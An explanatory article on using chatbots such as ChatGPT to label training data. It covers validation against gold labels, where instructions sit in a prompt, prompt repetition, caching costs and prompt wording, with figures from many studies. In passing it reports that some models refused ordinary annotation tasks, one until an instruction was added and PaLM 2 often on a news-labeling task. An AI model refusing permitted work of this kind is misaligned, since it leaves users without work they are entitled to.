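# Chatbots as Zero-Shot Annotators of Training Data: How Prompts Change the Labels and Which Biases Reach the Trained Model

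## How a chatbot's answers become training labels

Text annotation means attaching labels to texts, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, abusive or not abusive. Developers need labeled examples to train text classifiers, and social scientists need labels to count things in speeches, news and posts. Trained assistants and paid crowd workers used to do this work, but since about 2021 developers and researchers have given some of it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A zero-shot prompt gives the model instructions but no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some examples with their answers. When the chatbot's answers are used to train a second, usually smaller model, the chatbot is called the annotator and the second model is called the student.

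### One job from start to finish

Suppose a news site has 50,000 reader comments, all unlabeled, and wants a filter that flags abuse. The developer starts with a codebook, the written rules that define each category and set out how to assign it. For a small job the whole codebook fits inside a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap where a script pastes each comment in turn:

```
You will read one comment posted under a news article.
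Decide whether the comment is abusive.

The label ABUSIVE applies to comments that insult, threaten or demean a person or group. NOT_ABUSIVE applies to every other comment, including harsh criticism of ideas, policies or organizations.

Answer with one label only: ABUSIVE or NOT_ABUSIVE.

Comment: {comment}
```

The template contains a task description and a definition of each category, as do the zero-shot prompts that He, Lin and colleagues (2023) used in *AnnoLLM*. The line about the answer's format is there for the software that processes the reply. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) says that prompt design is often the most consequential decision in an annotation project.

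The script sends each filled template to the chatbot through an API, the interface that programs use in place of a chat window. Most researchers send one text per request. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, opened a new session for every tweet so that earlier tweets could not influence the next label. Sending texts one at a time is expensive because every request repeats the instructions. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, calculated that coding 100,000 texts on four questions takes 400,000 requests if each holds one text and one question, but 4,000 if each holds 25 texts and all four questions. Six of the eight models they tested lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 texts in a request. Their prompts included two examples per category, so the result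 may not hold for prompts without examples.

Next, a parser turns the reply into a label. This is trivial if the reply is exactly "ABUSIVE", but a chatbot may also return "Abusive.", a sentence of explanation, or a refusal. A parser that searches for the string "ABUSIVE" will also find it inside "NOT_ABUSIVE", so comments the chatbot labeled harmless enter the training set as abuse. Developers therefore often ask for a fixed machine-readable format. When Pipal and colleagues asked for a list of labels in such a format, the share of unusable replies never exceeded 1.5 percent for six models. Two small OpenAI reasoning models produced many more unusable replies when a request held 250 tweets or more, and one of them sometimes refused the task until the researchers added an instruction.

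The resulting file pairs each comment with its label. The developer uses it to fine-tune the student, which means training an existing small model further on the new task. For each comment, the student outputs a probability that the comment is abusive, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring that probability closer to the annotator's label, whether or not the label is correct.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and Sperduti (2025), in *LLMs as Data Annotators*, tested this sequence on named-entity recognition, the task of marking which words in a sentence name entities such as people, places and organizations. They had four open-weight LLMs and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label real sentences. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, on the labels and scored it on a separate test set, averaging over five training runs. Zero-shot prompting was their baseline, and their other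 prompts added 25 to 75 examples. They wanted a smaller model because calling a commercial one on every new text costs money indefinitely, and some organizations cannot send private documents to an outside company.

### Labels, summaries and preferences

The abuse filter uses category labels. The annotator picks from a closed list, and the parser can reject anything off the list.

Annotators also write summaries, and a student trained on them learns to summarize similar documents. A summary doesn't have to match a fixed list of answers, so the parser accepts one with an invented fact as readily as a faithful one. Developers also collect ratings, where the annotator scores one answer to a question, and preferences, where it picks the better of two. A student trained on these judgments can score new answers, and developers can use the scores to steer a chatbot toward answers that score well.

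Researchers often call that last use "LLM-as-a-judge", a loose term. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates annotator-oriented uses, which supply labels or explanations for later analysis or training, from evaluator-oriented uses, which assess the output of an earlier processing step. A preference that ends up in a training set fits both categories.

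The news site has real comments and needs only the labels. A developer with no comments could ask the chatbot to write some abusive and some harmless ones, choosing each label before the text is written. This is also cheap. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 3,000 sentiment examples written by GPT-3 cost $14.37 and took about 46 minutes, but notes a gap in quality compared with human data. Invented texts may also be unlike anything people write, a problem that labeling real comments avoids.

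He and colleagues used LLMs both to generate data and to filter it. They asked ChatGPT to invent conversations that a given passage could answer, but much of the wording came straight from the passage, which would have made the matching task too easy. So they had ChatGPT expand the passage first and base the conversation on the expanded version. Some conversations then drifted away from the original passage, and they used an LLM annotator to find and discard those.

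### Why developers and researchers do it

Chatbot labels first appealed because they were cheap, and early accuracy results supported their use. Gilardi and colleagues had trained research assistants, crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and ChatGPT (the spring 2023 version, which ran on GPT-3.5) label 6,183 tweets and news articles using the same codebook. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet concerned content moderation and which side it took on an American internet law. With zero-shot prompts, ChatGPT matched the trained assistants' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did, on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the crowd price.

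The same study reported that two ChatGPT runs gave the same label 91 percent of the time, or 97 percent on a setting that reduces randomness, while two trained assistants agreed 79 percent of the time and two crowd workers 56 percent. This consistency is less impressive than ChatGPT's accuracy, because a chatbot that made the same mistake on every run would agree with itself 100 percent of the time. On a new sample of tweets from January 2023, however, ChatGPT correctly judged whether a tweet concerned content moderation, a yes-or-no question, only 59 percent of the time. It repeatedly misjudged tweets about the suspension of particular users.

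He et al. got more mixed results the same year with text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model. They tested it on three tasks: judging whether a search query and a keyword are related, answering yes/no questions about a passage, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-3.5 models.

| Task (percent correct, test set) | Humans | Zero-shot | Few-shot with explanations |
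|---|---|---|---|
| Query and keyword | 71.5 | 70.0 | 75.6 |
| Yes/no questions | 89 | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| Word sense | 80 | 59.8 | 69.2 |

The human figures for the last two tasks come from samples of at most a few hundred items. Still, only the few-shot results support the title's claim of "better crowdsourced annotators", and those prompts included worked examples with explanations written by ChatGPT. With instructions alone, the model scored below the humans on all three tasks, and on word sense it was not far above chance.

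Newer evidence favors the chatbots more clearly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested 13 models released up to April 2026, seven of them open-weight, and found that recent ones agreed with three political science Ph.D. students considerably more than 165 crowd workers did. Prices have also fallen. Pipal and colleagues paid about $152 for 963,151 labels, most of them in batches, or roughly a sixtieth of a cent each. Crowdsourced answers are also no longer purely human. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers said they had seen answers generated by an LLM.

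A developer who can afford some human labels can train on those directly instead of using a chatbot's. In *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open-weight models on between 50 and 1,500 human-labeled texts and found that the tuned models could match or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with zero-shot prompts. A chatbot annotator therefore makes most sense when even a few hundred careful labels are hard to get and the vendor's terms of use permit the training.

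*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) covers 2,143 papers from top social science journals between 2022 and late 2025. In 27 of them, a little over one percent, researchers had prompted an LLM to measure a social concept, and in 25 of the 27 the model annotated or coded data. Most of those papers used the labels directly in their main analysis. These journals publish slowly, so the share may understate current use. The review does not count commercial developers who train student models. Support for the method is more widespread than its use in these journals. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested LLM annotation for social science or gave guidance on it, and 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. Of those 85, 48 disregarded validation, the step of checking the labels against an independent standard.

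### Measuring labels against human ones

That standard is usually a set of gold labels, which careful human annotators assign. Suppose the news site has such annotators label 200 of its comments, runs the prompt on the same 200, and counts the outcomes in a confusion table.

| | Annotator: abusive | Annotator: not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold: abusive | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Gold: not abusive | 20 | 140 | 160 |
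| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of matches, here 170 out of 200, or 85 percent. This makes the annotator look better than it is, because a program that marked every comment as harmless would score 80 percent.

Precision is the share of the annotator's "abusive" labels that are correct, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of truly abusive comments that the annotator finds, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here and is low whenever either precision or recall is low. For the harmless comments, precision is 0.93, recall is 0.88 and F1 is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over the classes, about 0.78 here, so the 40 abusive comments count as much as the 160 harmless ones. The program that never flags anything gets a macro-F1 of 0.44.

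Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, and it treats neither side as the truth. The formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The observed disagreement is 30 comments in 200, or 0.15. The chance level is calculated from all 400 labels from both sides, of which 90 are "abusive" and 310 are not. Two of these labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (90/400) × (310/399), about 0.35. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.35, about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level.

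Even a few disagreements about a rare category lower alpha sharply. If two annotators each flag 10 of 200 comments and have only four in common, they agree on 94 percent of the comments, but alpha is 0.37. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in four of the 14 studies they replicated. In those four, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, and the human coders agreed on more than 85 percent of the texts, but alpha was below 0.45.

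None of these numbers distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error is a labeling mistake that features of the text do not predict. If the annotator's 20 false alarms have nothing in common in length, topic, dialect or tone, they are random errors. A systematic error recurs on a recognizable kind of text, as ChatGPT's errors did on tweets about suspended users. Systematic errors do more damage in training data because a student can learn them along with the task.

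### What a gold label can settle

Gold labels are produced in different ways. Gilardi and colleagues computed accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators had agreed. This leaves out the texts that people find hardest, which a student model will also have to label in daily use. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, resolved disagreements over labels instead of discarding them. Two people independently recorded how published papers described their annotation work, then discussed every difference, and a third decided what was left. The researchers still dropped 20 of their 61 papers, either because the annotators could not settle how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because they found more than three difficult ones in it. The finished set covered 72 annotation tasks and cost about €6,300 in staff time. Agreement among the humans was an alpha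 of only 0.585, even though questions about what a paper reports sound fairly factual.

A chatbot's label can differ from the gold label because the chatbot is wrong, the gold label is wrong, or the codebook allows both answers. For example, under the news site's prompt, the comment "Only a fool would vote for this budget" both demeans a group of people and harshly criticizes a policy. Its gold label records which reading the human team chose. Comparing the chatbot's label with the gold label shows whether the chatbot follows that reading, but not whether the reading is correct, because the codebook does not decide the case.

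Nakamura and colleagues argue that much disagreement is of this kind. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed best, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the human average was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with the coders. The models also disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that the humans had disagreed about. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, but two small open-weight ones got worse.

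They conclude from this that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders. That seems fair for the average label, with some reservations. Their coders were the three authors, who had no training on the tasks and did not discuss hard cases, so a practiced team would probably be harder for the models to match. GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, also helped draft the codebooks, although a check on three studies with more detailed original codebooks gave similar results.

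Even if a chatbot agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, its mistakes in a training set may be concentrated in one kind of comment. Comparing its labels with those of a model that has the same bias won't reveal the problem, because the two will agree. Gold labels can reveal it where people agree. If nearly all trained readers call a certain kind of comment harmless under a clear rule and the chatbot keeps marking it abusive, the chatbot is wrong about those comments, even if others are ambiguous.

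## Where the instruction sits in the prompt

The abuse prompt puts the task description and the label definitions above the comment, but they could also go below it. The order would hardly matter to a human annotator, but it affects how most language models process each part, and in some tests it has changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

An instruction-first prompt has the instructions above the text, an instruction-last prompt has them below it, and a both-ends prompt has a copy on each side. The instructions are everything in the prompt except the text: the task description, the label definitions and the required answer format.

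### How causal attention treats each order

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a hidden state for each one. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The model revises it layer by layer, and in each layer a step called attention adds information from the states of other tokens. Most language models use causal attention, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In symbols, the state of token number t depends on tokens 1 to t and on nothing later:

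h_t = f(x_1, ..., x_t)

Take the comment "Only a fool would vote for this budget" in the instruction-first prompt.

1. The model processes the definition of ABUSIVE, "comments that insult, threaten or demean a person or group". The comment has not appeared yet, so the states of these tokens are the same for all 50,000 comments.
2. The model processes the comment. The token "fool" can draw on the definition, so its state can already mark a possible insult.
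3. At the end of the prompt, the model chooses the first token of its answer. This last position can draw on the definition and the comment, but the definition's states still contain nothing about this comment.

In an instruction-last prompt, the model processes "fool" before any mention of abuse, so the word's state is the same whether the instruction asks for a translation, a summary or a grammar check. The definition comes after the comment, so its tokens can draw on the comment. The state of "demean a person or group" can therefore reflect that the comment contains a possible target, the budget's supporters.

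A both-ends prompt allows both. The comment's tokens can draw on the first copy of the definitions, and the second copy can draw on the comment:

```
You will read one comment posted under a news article and decide whether it is abusive.
[definitions of ABUSIVE and NOT_ABUSIVE]

Comment: {comment}

Decide whether the comment above is abusive.
[the same definitions again]
Answer with one label only: ABUSIVE or NOT_ABUSIVE.
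```

At the last position in the prompt, the model can attend to everything before it, whether the instruction or the text comes first. The order only changes how much of the comparison between text and definitions the model can do while reading the prompt, and how much it must do in the single step before it answers. A strong enough model could do the whole comparison in that step, so only experiments can show how much the order affects the labels.

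### The order in reading tests

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, ran the most thorough of these experiments. They tested 21 fairly small open-weight models with causal attention (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four reading tests with four answer options per question. The models averaged 69.3 percent correct when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5 percent when it came after them, about the same as with no passage.

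The researchers considered two explanations besides causal attention. One was familiarity, since training data may contain more prompts that start with the passage. If models had picked up this familiarity from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, tuned models should show a larger gap than raw ones. The gaps were almost equal, at 14.1 and 14.7 points. Adding five worked examples in the low-scoring order raised accuracy in that order by only 3.1 points. Comparing tuned and raw models doesn't rule out familiarity from the raw models' own training text, which probably includes many exams that print the passage first.

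Ok and Lee tested the other explanation, that a model might forget the options while it processes a passage that follows them. They asked the models to repeat each option word for word, and the models succeeded 94.7 percent of the time with the options before the passage and 93.5 percent with the options after it. The models still had access to the options but used them poorly.

If causal attention causes the gap, models without it should score about the same in both orders. The near-zero gap in encoder-only models such as BERT, in which every token can draw on every other, is not useful evidence, because these models scored between 21 and 24 percent, no better than guessing among four options. Flan-T5 is a better comparison because it could do the tests and it processes the whole prompt in both directions before it writes an answer. Its gap was 2.3 points. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model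 that also lets tokens draw on later ones, scored between 77 and 80 percent in both orders. FalconMamba, which processes text strictly from left to right without using attention, had a gap of more than 18 points. These comparisons also count against the familiarity explanation, unless Flan-T5 and Dream were trained on very different text.

Ok and Lee also intervened in the models directly.

| Prompt | Percent correct, average |
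|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3 |
| Same, but the options cannot draw on the passage | 42.5 |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5 |
| Same, with the options' hidden states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5 |
| Same, with the options repeated after the passage | 62.8 |

The average drop to 42.5 percent is misleading because the model families differed widely. When the researchers blocked the options from drawing on the passage, the Llama and Gemma models lost about 12 points, close to what they lost with the reversed order. The Qwen models lost about 40, and several fell to chance. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 98 to 25 percent on a science test where it scored 93 percent with the question first. The block must have damaged more than access to the passage in those models. Copying the hidden states helped most Qwen and Gemma models, but the Llama models gained nothing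 on average.

Repeating the options is a cruder intervention because it also moves them next to the answer. But it improved the average score of each of the 21 models, and anyone can do it by editing the prompt.

Step-by-step reasoning should help for the same reason. Each token of the reasoning comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it, so the model has many steps in which to compare the passage with the options. In the 21 models, reasoning cut the gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points, but the improvement is not clear-cut, because scores with reasoning were lower in both orders (58.1 and 50.6 percent) and the researchers had to score those answers differently. The result was clearer for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial model. Without reasoning, it scored 87.4 percent with the passage first and 75.5 percent with the passage last. With reasoning, it scored 92.9 and 90.9 percent.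 Even without reasoning, Gemini made some use of a late passage, since it scored only 66.4 percent with no passage.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice reading. Ok and Lee found a similar gap when ten of the models wrote short free-form answers, with the question before or after the text, but they did not test annotation with a codebook, so applying their result to labels is an inference. The comment would correspond to the passage and the label definitions to the options, which makes the usual instruction-first annotation prompt the low-scoring order. The loss may be smaller for annotation, however, because a definition of abuse makes sense by itself, while the options in a reading test are claims about one particular passage and mean little without it. A model also probably learned most of what it needs to apply such a definition during training.

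### Repeating the whole prompt

If each part of a prompt benefits from coming after the other parts, a developer can send the prompt twice in one request, so that every token in the second copy can draw on a complete first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), using seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in February and March 2025. They used seven benchmarks and ran the three multiple-choice ones in two orders, which made 70 combinations of model and test. When they told the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 combinations and significantly reduced it in none.

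Their threshold for significance was loose (p below 0.1), but chance would have produced only about seven significant results, some of them losses. Fourteen of the 70 tests came from two artificial tasks that they had designed to show the benefit. In one, the model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21 to 97 percent. This is an extreme case, because the model processes the whole list before it reaches the request for the 25th name. On the ordinary multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it, as expected with causal attention.

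Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not improve accuracy, so the benefit comes from the repeated content. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, repetition won 5 of 28 tests, lost one and tied the rest. They point out that reasoning often starts by restating the request, so a model that reasons may already repeat it.

None of Leviathan and colleagues' benchmarks was an annotation task, and newer models have replaced most of the seven they tested. Still, the test covered commercial models, and repeating the whole prompt is easy to do. It doubles the input that the developer pays for, but not the output. Answers took no longer to arrive, except from the Claude models when requests were very long. Putting the instructions both before and after the text is cheaper because the text isn't repeated, but it might also help less. Repeating only the question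 brought no gain in an earlier experiment that Leviathan and colleagues cite, but repeating only the options clearly helped in Ok and Lee's tests.

### An older explanation: instruction forgetting

Before these studies, researchers mostly attributed the problem to distance. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) argued in *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models* that attention favors nearby tokens, so a model may give little weight to an instruction placed above a long article by the time it starts to write. They called this "instruction forgetting" and proposed moving the instruction below the text.

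Researchers fine-tuned two families of open-weight models, LLaMA and BLOOMZ, on translation and summarization, once with the instruction first and once with it last. The instruction-last versions usually did better. On news summaries, one model's score for word overlap with human-written summaries rose from 35.4 to 38.9, and two others gained about 0.6 and 1.1 points. Two linguists also checked 1,000 English-to-Chinese translations and found invented content, or a failure to translate at all, in 4.8 percent of the instruction-first model's outputs and 1.7 percent of the instruction-last model's.

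Liu and colleagues also offered a mathematical argument. Write x for the text, i for the instruction and y for the response. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, i) = p(y) · p(x | y) · p(i | y, x) ÷ [p(x) · p(i | x)].

They assumed that text and response are independent until an instruction links them, so that p(x | y) approximately equals p(x), and they treated p(i | x) as a constant. This leaves p(y) · p(i | y, x), where the first factor measures the fluency of the response and the second measures how well it reveals which instruction the model followed. For the instruction-first format, expanding the formula in the other order gave them p(y) · p(x | y, i), where the second factor measures how well the response covers the text. They concluded that instruction-last training teaches models to follow instructions, while instruction-first training teaches them to cover the text.

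The argument fails because p(y | x, i) is the same whichever condition comes first, and either expansion is valid for either format. The independence assumption is also odd for translation, where the response depends very strongly on the text. So only the experiments support their claim.

Those experiments trained each model on the same prompt layout it was later used with, so they don't show what happens when someone rearranges a prompt for a finished chatbot. The word-for-word recall in Ok and Lee's tests counts against forgetting as an explanation, at least for newer models and passages of a few hundred words. For texts of many thousands of words, distance could still matter in addition to causal attention.

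*Sample Design Engineering* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later fine-tuning study, came to the opposite conclusion. It trained six models of about 7 billion parameters to rate what Chinese customer reviews said about food, price, noise and other aspects. Training with the instruction first generally gave more accurate ratings than training with it last. When the test reviews covered the same aspects as the training reviews, the gain was rarely more than about 0.03 on weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The gain was sometimes larger on new aspects, but malformed replies sometimes increased too, in one test from 10 to 385 out of 7,969.

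Guo and colleagues also explained their result by distance. They suggested that customers tend to put their main opinion at the start of a review, and that an instruction just above the review directs more attention to that opinion. Liu and colleagues had used the same preference for nearby tokens to argue for putting the instruction next to the answer. Distance can therefore be used to support either order, so it doesn't help a developer choose. Guo and colleagues' study also provides little evidence about zero-shot annotation, because their models mostly failed to produce usable answers before training. With two examples in the prompt and no training, putting the instruction first helped most of the models.

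### Conflicting advice for finished models

Anthropic and OpenAI give conflicting advice on where to put instructions relative to a long text. For inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends placing long documents at the top, above the question, the instructions and any examples. The guide, which covers the current Claude models, says this improves performance across all models but does not say by how much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting instructions both above and below a long text, because the company found that this works better than either position alone. If the instructions appear only once, it says they work better above the text than below.

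Neither company published the tests behind its advice. The two guides also describe quite different products, since GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. OpenAI's result may be due to the large amount of irrelevant text in a very long document, because a model that has already processed the instructions can pick out what matters as it goes. In a short reading passage nearly everything may be relevant, so the models in Ok and Lee's tests would have gained less from seeing the question early.

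*BAMBOO* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for all three layouts on long texts. The table gives the scores for a long-context version of GPT-3.5 on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens.

| Task | Instruction first | Instruction last | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a meeting (% correct) | 73 | 80 | 79 |
| Questions about a research paper (% correct) | 71 | 77 | 80 |
| Who said the last line of a TV dialogue? (% correct) | 33 | 20 | 31 |
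| Who said the last line of a meeting dialogue? (% correct) | 45 | 16 | 29 |
| Does a statement fit a paper? (F1) | 79.7 | 77.3 | 75.5 |

Putting the instruction last worked better than putting it first for questions about a text, as in the reading tests. It worked much worse for naming the speaker of the last line, perhaps because each earlier line is followed directly by its speaker's name, and an instruction at the end separates the last line from the missing name. Putting the instruction at both ends usually worked almost as well as the better of the other two layouts, but it did much worse than that on the meeting dialogues. Most of these tasks had only 100 items, so a three-point difference is three items, and the ranking of the layouts sometimes changed on longer texts or with another model.

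The last row is the most like annotation, because the model had to give one of two labels. The differences in that row are small, but the test was not very sensitive. A program that always gave the positive label would score 66.7, and the three open-weight models that Dong and colleagues tested in all three layouts mostly scored close to that.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, found that the position of an instruction mattered little for models that reason before answering. Moving the instruction from below a competition mathematics problem to above it changed the scores of open-weight reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 by less than two percentage points, and rerunning the same prompt changed them by up to 1.4 points. This agrees with the small gap that Gemini showed once it reasoned. But the instruction was a single line telling the model to think step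 by step and put its final answer in a box. A model can solve the problem without that line, whereas it needs the codebook to label comments correctly under it, so the result does not show that the position of a long set of definitions is harmless.

A developer also can't assume that a reasoning model will reason about every comment. According to Anthropic, thinking is always on in its newest models, but most of them answer directly when a request is easy. These models may well treat a short comment with two possible labels as easy, even if human annotators disagree about it.

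### What each order costs

The order of the prompt also affects its cost. Under causal attention, the hidden states for the first part of a prompt do not depend on what follows, so if two requests start with exactly the same tokens, the vendor can store the intermediate results for those tokens and reuse them. This is called prompt caching, and vendors usually charge much less for the reused tokens. Nothing after the first difference between the prompts can be reused.

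Suppose the news site's codebook grows to 2,000 tokens and the average comment has 60. Labeling 50,000 comments one at a time would then take roughly these amounts of input:

| Layout | Tokens at full price | Tokens from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction first | 3 million | 100 million |
| Instruction last | 103 million | 0 |
| Both ends | 103 million | 100 million |

The instruction-last prompt starts with a different comment each time, so there is nothing to reuse. The both-ends prompt can reuse its first copy of the codebook, but the second copy comes after the comment and costs full price every time. Shortening the second copy to the label names and the most important rules would save most of that money but lose some of the benefit. These figures hold only if every request after the first finds the codebook in the cache. Vendors delete stored results after a while and generally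 don't cache very short prompts, so the original abuse prompt might not be cached at all.

When a researcher asks several questions about one long text, caching can make it cheaper to put the text first. Suppose the researcher asks ten questions of 200 tokens each about a 20,000-token report, in separate requests. If the report comes first, the researcher pays full price for it once and reuses it nine times, for a total of 22,000 tokens at full price and 180,000 from the cache. If the question comes first, every prompt differs from the start, so all 202,000 tokens cost full price. A both-ends prompt that opens with the question has the same problem. The researcher can avoid this by opening with a general task description that stays the same in all ten requests and putting the specific question after the report.

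### Choosing an order for short and for long texts

For short texts such as comments and posts, there is no strong reason to drop the instruction-first prompt, which is the cheapest layout when the codebook is long. No study described here shows that it produces worse labels for such texts. In Ok and Lee's tests, the order lowered scores by 6 to 7 points with the shortest passages and by more than 20 with the longer ones. Length may not fully explain the gap, because one of the short tests was so hard and the other so easy that the order could make little difference. Even a 6-point difference would be worth finding, so a developer whose annotator answers without reasoning could try a both-ends or fully repeated prompt on the gold-labeled comments before paying for the whole job. If the annotator reasons about each comment, the order will probably matter less than the wording of the definitions.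 Either way, the layout should stay the same for the whole job, because changing it halfway through could give similar comments different labels.

A batch of short texts makes a long prompt. With 100 comments in one request, the last can be several thousand tokens from instructions at the top. Repeating the instructions at the bottom adds few tokens per comment, because all 100 comments share the extra copy.

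For long texts such as reports and transcripts, the order is worth testing separately, because the differences are larger and the advice conflicts. A both-ends prompt is a reasonable default. It did best in OpenAI's tests, it usually came close to the best layout in Dong and colleagues' results, and repeating the instructions adds little to the cost of processing a long document. For several questions about one document, or for a current Claude model, the document should come first. Anthropic also suggests asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it does the task. The model writes the quotes after processing both the document and the instructions, so they can draw on both, and the label can then draw on the quotes.

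## How the wording and content of the instruction change the labels

A developer can rewrite an instruction as well as move it. Some rewrites add information about the categories, while others only reword what is already there. Studies that report large prompt effects have often mixed the two kinds, which need different remedies.

### Information and surface variation

The information in a prompt is everything that helps determine which label a text should get, such as definitions, decision rules and background on the texts. A surface variation changes the prompt's format, framing or phrasing but not its information. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) use "prompt brittleness" to mean how much labels change under surface variation. The abuse prompt from the first section can be changed in its information or only in its surface form.

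| Change to the abuse prompt | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Put the two definitions in a bulleted list | Surface |
| Write "Please determine" instead of "Decide" | Surface |
| Open with "You are an experienced content moderator" | Mostly surface |
| Rename ABUSIVE to OFFENSIVE | Surface in intent, but the words differ in meaning |
| Delete the definitions and keep only the label names | Information |
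| Add "Label a comment ABUSIVE if it insults people for holding an opinion, even if it also criticizes a policy" | Information |

The added rule determines how to label the comment "Only a fool would vote for this budget", which the original prompt leaves unclear, so a good annotator should take the rule into account. A bulleted list doesn't clarify how to label the comment, so the prompt is brittle if the label depends on the bullets.

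The persona and the new label name are harder to classify. "Offensive" also covers swearing with no target, and "content moderator" might bring in a particular platform's rules. Paraphrases are also hard to classify, because synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning. Some of the reported surface effects may therefore come from small changes in meaning.

Any of these changes can move the decision boundary, the line between the comments the annotator labels ABUSIVE and those it labels NOT_ABUSIVE. The boundary can move without changing accuracy. In the news site's test on 200 comments, the annotator made 20 false alarms and missed 10 abusive comments. If a reworded prompt led to 10 false alarms and 20 misses, accuracy would still be 85 percent, but the annotator would flag 30 comments instead of 50, and a student trained on its labels would be more lenient.

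### Definitions and decision rules

Without a definition, the annotator can rely only on the ordinary meaning of the label name. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested the effects of definitions and three other features of a zero-shot prompt. They wrote up to 16 versions of the prompt for each of four tasks: judging whether social media comments are toxic, rating the sentiment of film reviews on five levels, deciding how one tweet responds to a rumor in another, and naming the angle of news headlines about guns. They ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Falcon-7B, a small open-weight model, and collected 362,928 replies. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones have replaced them.

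The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy. Each figure is an average over all the prompts that share the feature.

| Feature (percent correct, GPT-3.5) | Toxicity | Sentiment | Rumor stance | News angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without → with definitions | 69.5 → 73.1 | not tested | 61.8 → 61.5 | 53.2 → 67.8 |
| Label → numerical scores | 74.0 → 68.6 | 46.4 → 35.9 | 69.9 → 53.4 | 67.5 → 53.3 |
| Without → with an explanation | 71.3 → 71.2 | 46.1 → 36.2 | 59.6 → 63.7 | 67.0 → 54.9 |
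| Standard → shortened wording | 73.4 → 69.2 | 39.5 → 43.0 | 63.4 → 60.0 | 63.6 → 58.1 |

Definitions helped most with the news angles, which have nine categories whose names are hard to understand without explanation. They also helped with toxicity, but GPT-3.5 did not do well on that task with any prompt feature. Human annotators had labeled 83 percent of the comments harmless, so labeling every comment harmless would have beaten every toxicity score in the table.

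Definitions sometimes made the other two models' replies unusable. Atreja and colleagues measured compliance, the share of replies that give a valid answer in the requested form, and calculated accuracy only on compliant replies. On the news task, adding definitions lowered compliance from 65 to 38 percent for Falcon and from 40 to less than 1 percent for PaLM 2, which often refused this task.

Çelebi and Penczynski repeated the comparison with much newer models and much longer definitions. They used three codebooks that economists had written for human annotators. One is for deciding whether a chat message in a group game contains a promise. The other two are for rating how many steps ahead a player reasons about the other players, in a voting game and in coordination games. In March and April 2026, they sent about 703,000 requests to GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and two open-weight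 models from Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 9B. The minimal prompt described the categories in one line, and the full prompt contained the codebook's text. Neither prompt included worked examples.

| Model (percent correct, minimal → full prompt) | Promises | Reasoning steps, voting | Reasoning steps, coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 | 49.6 → 81.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 60.9 → 64.3 | 52.5 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 68.9 |
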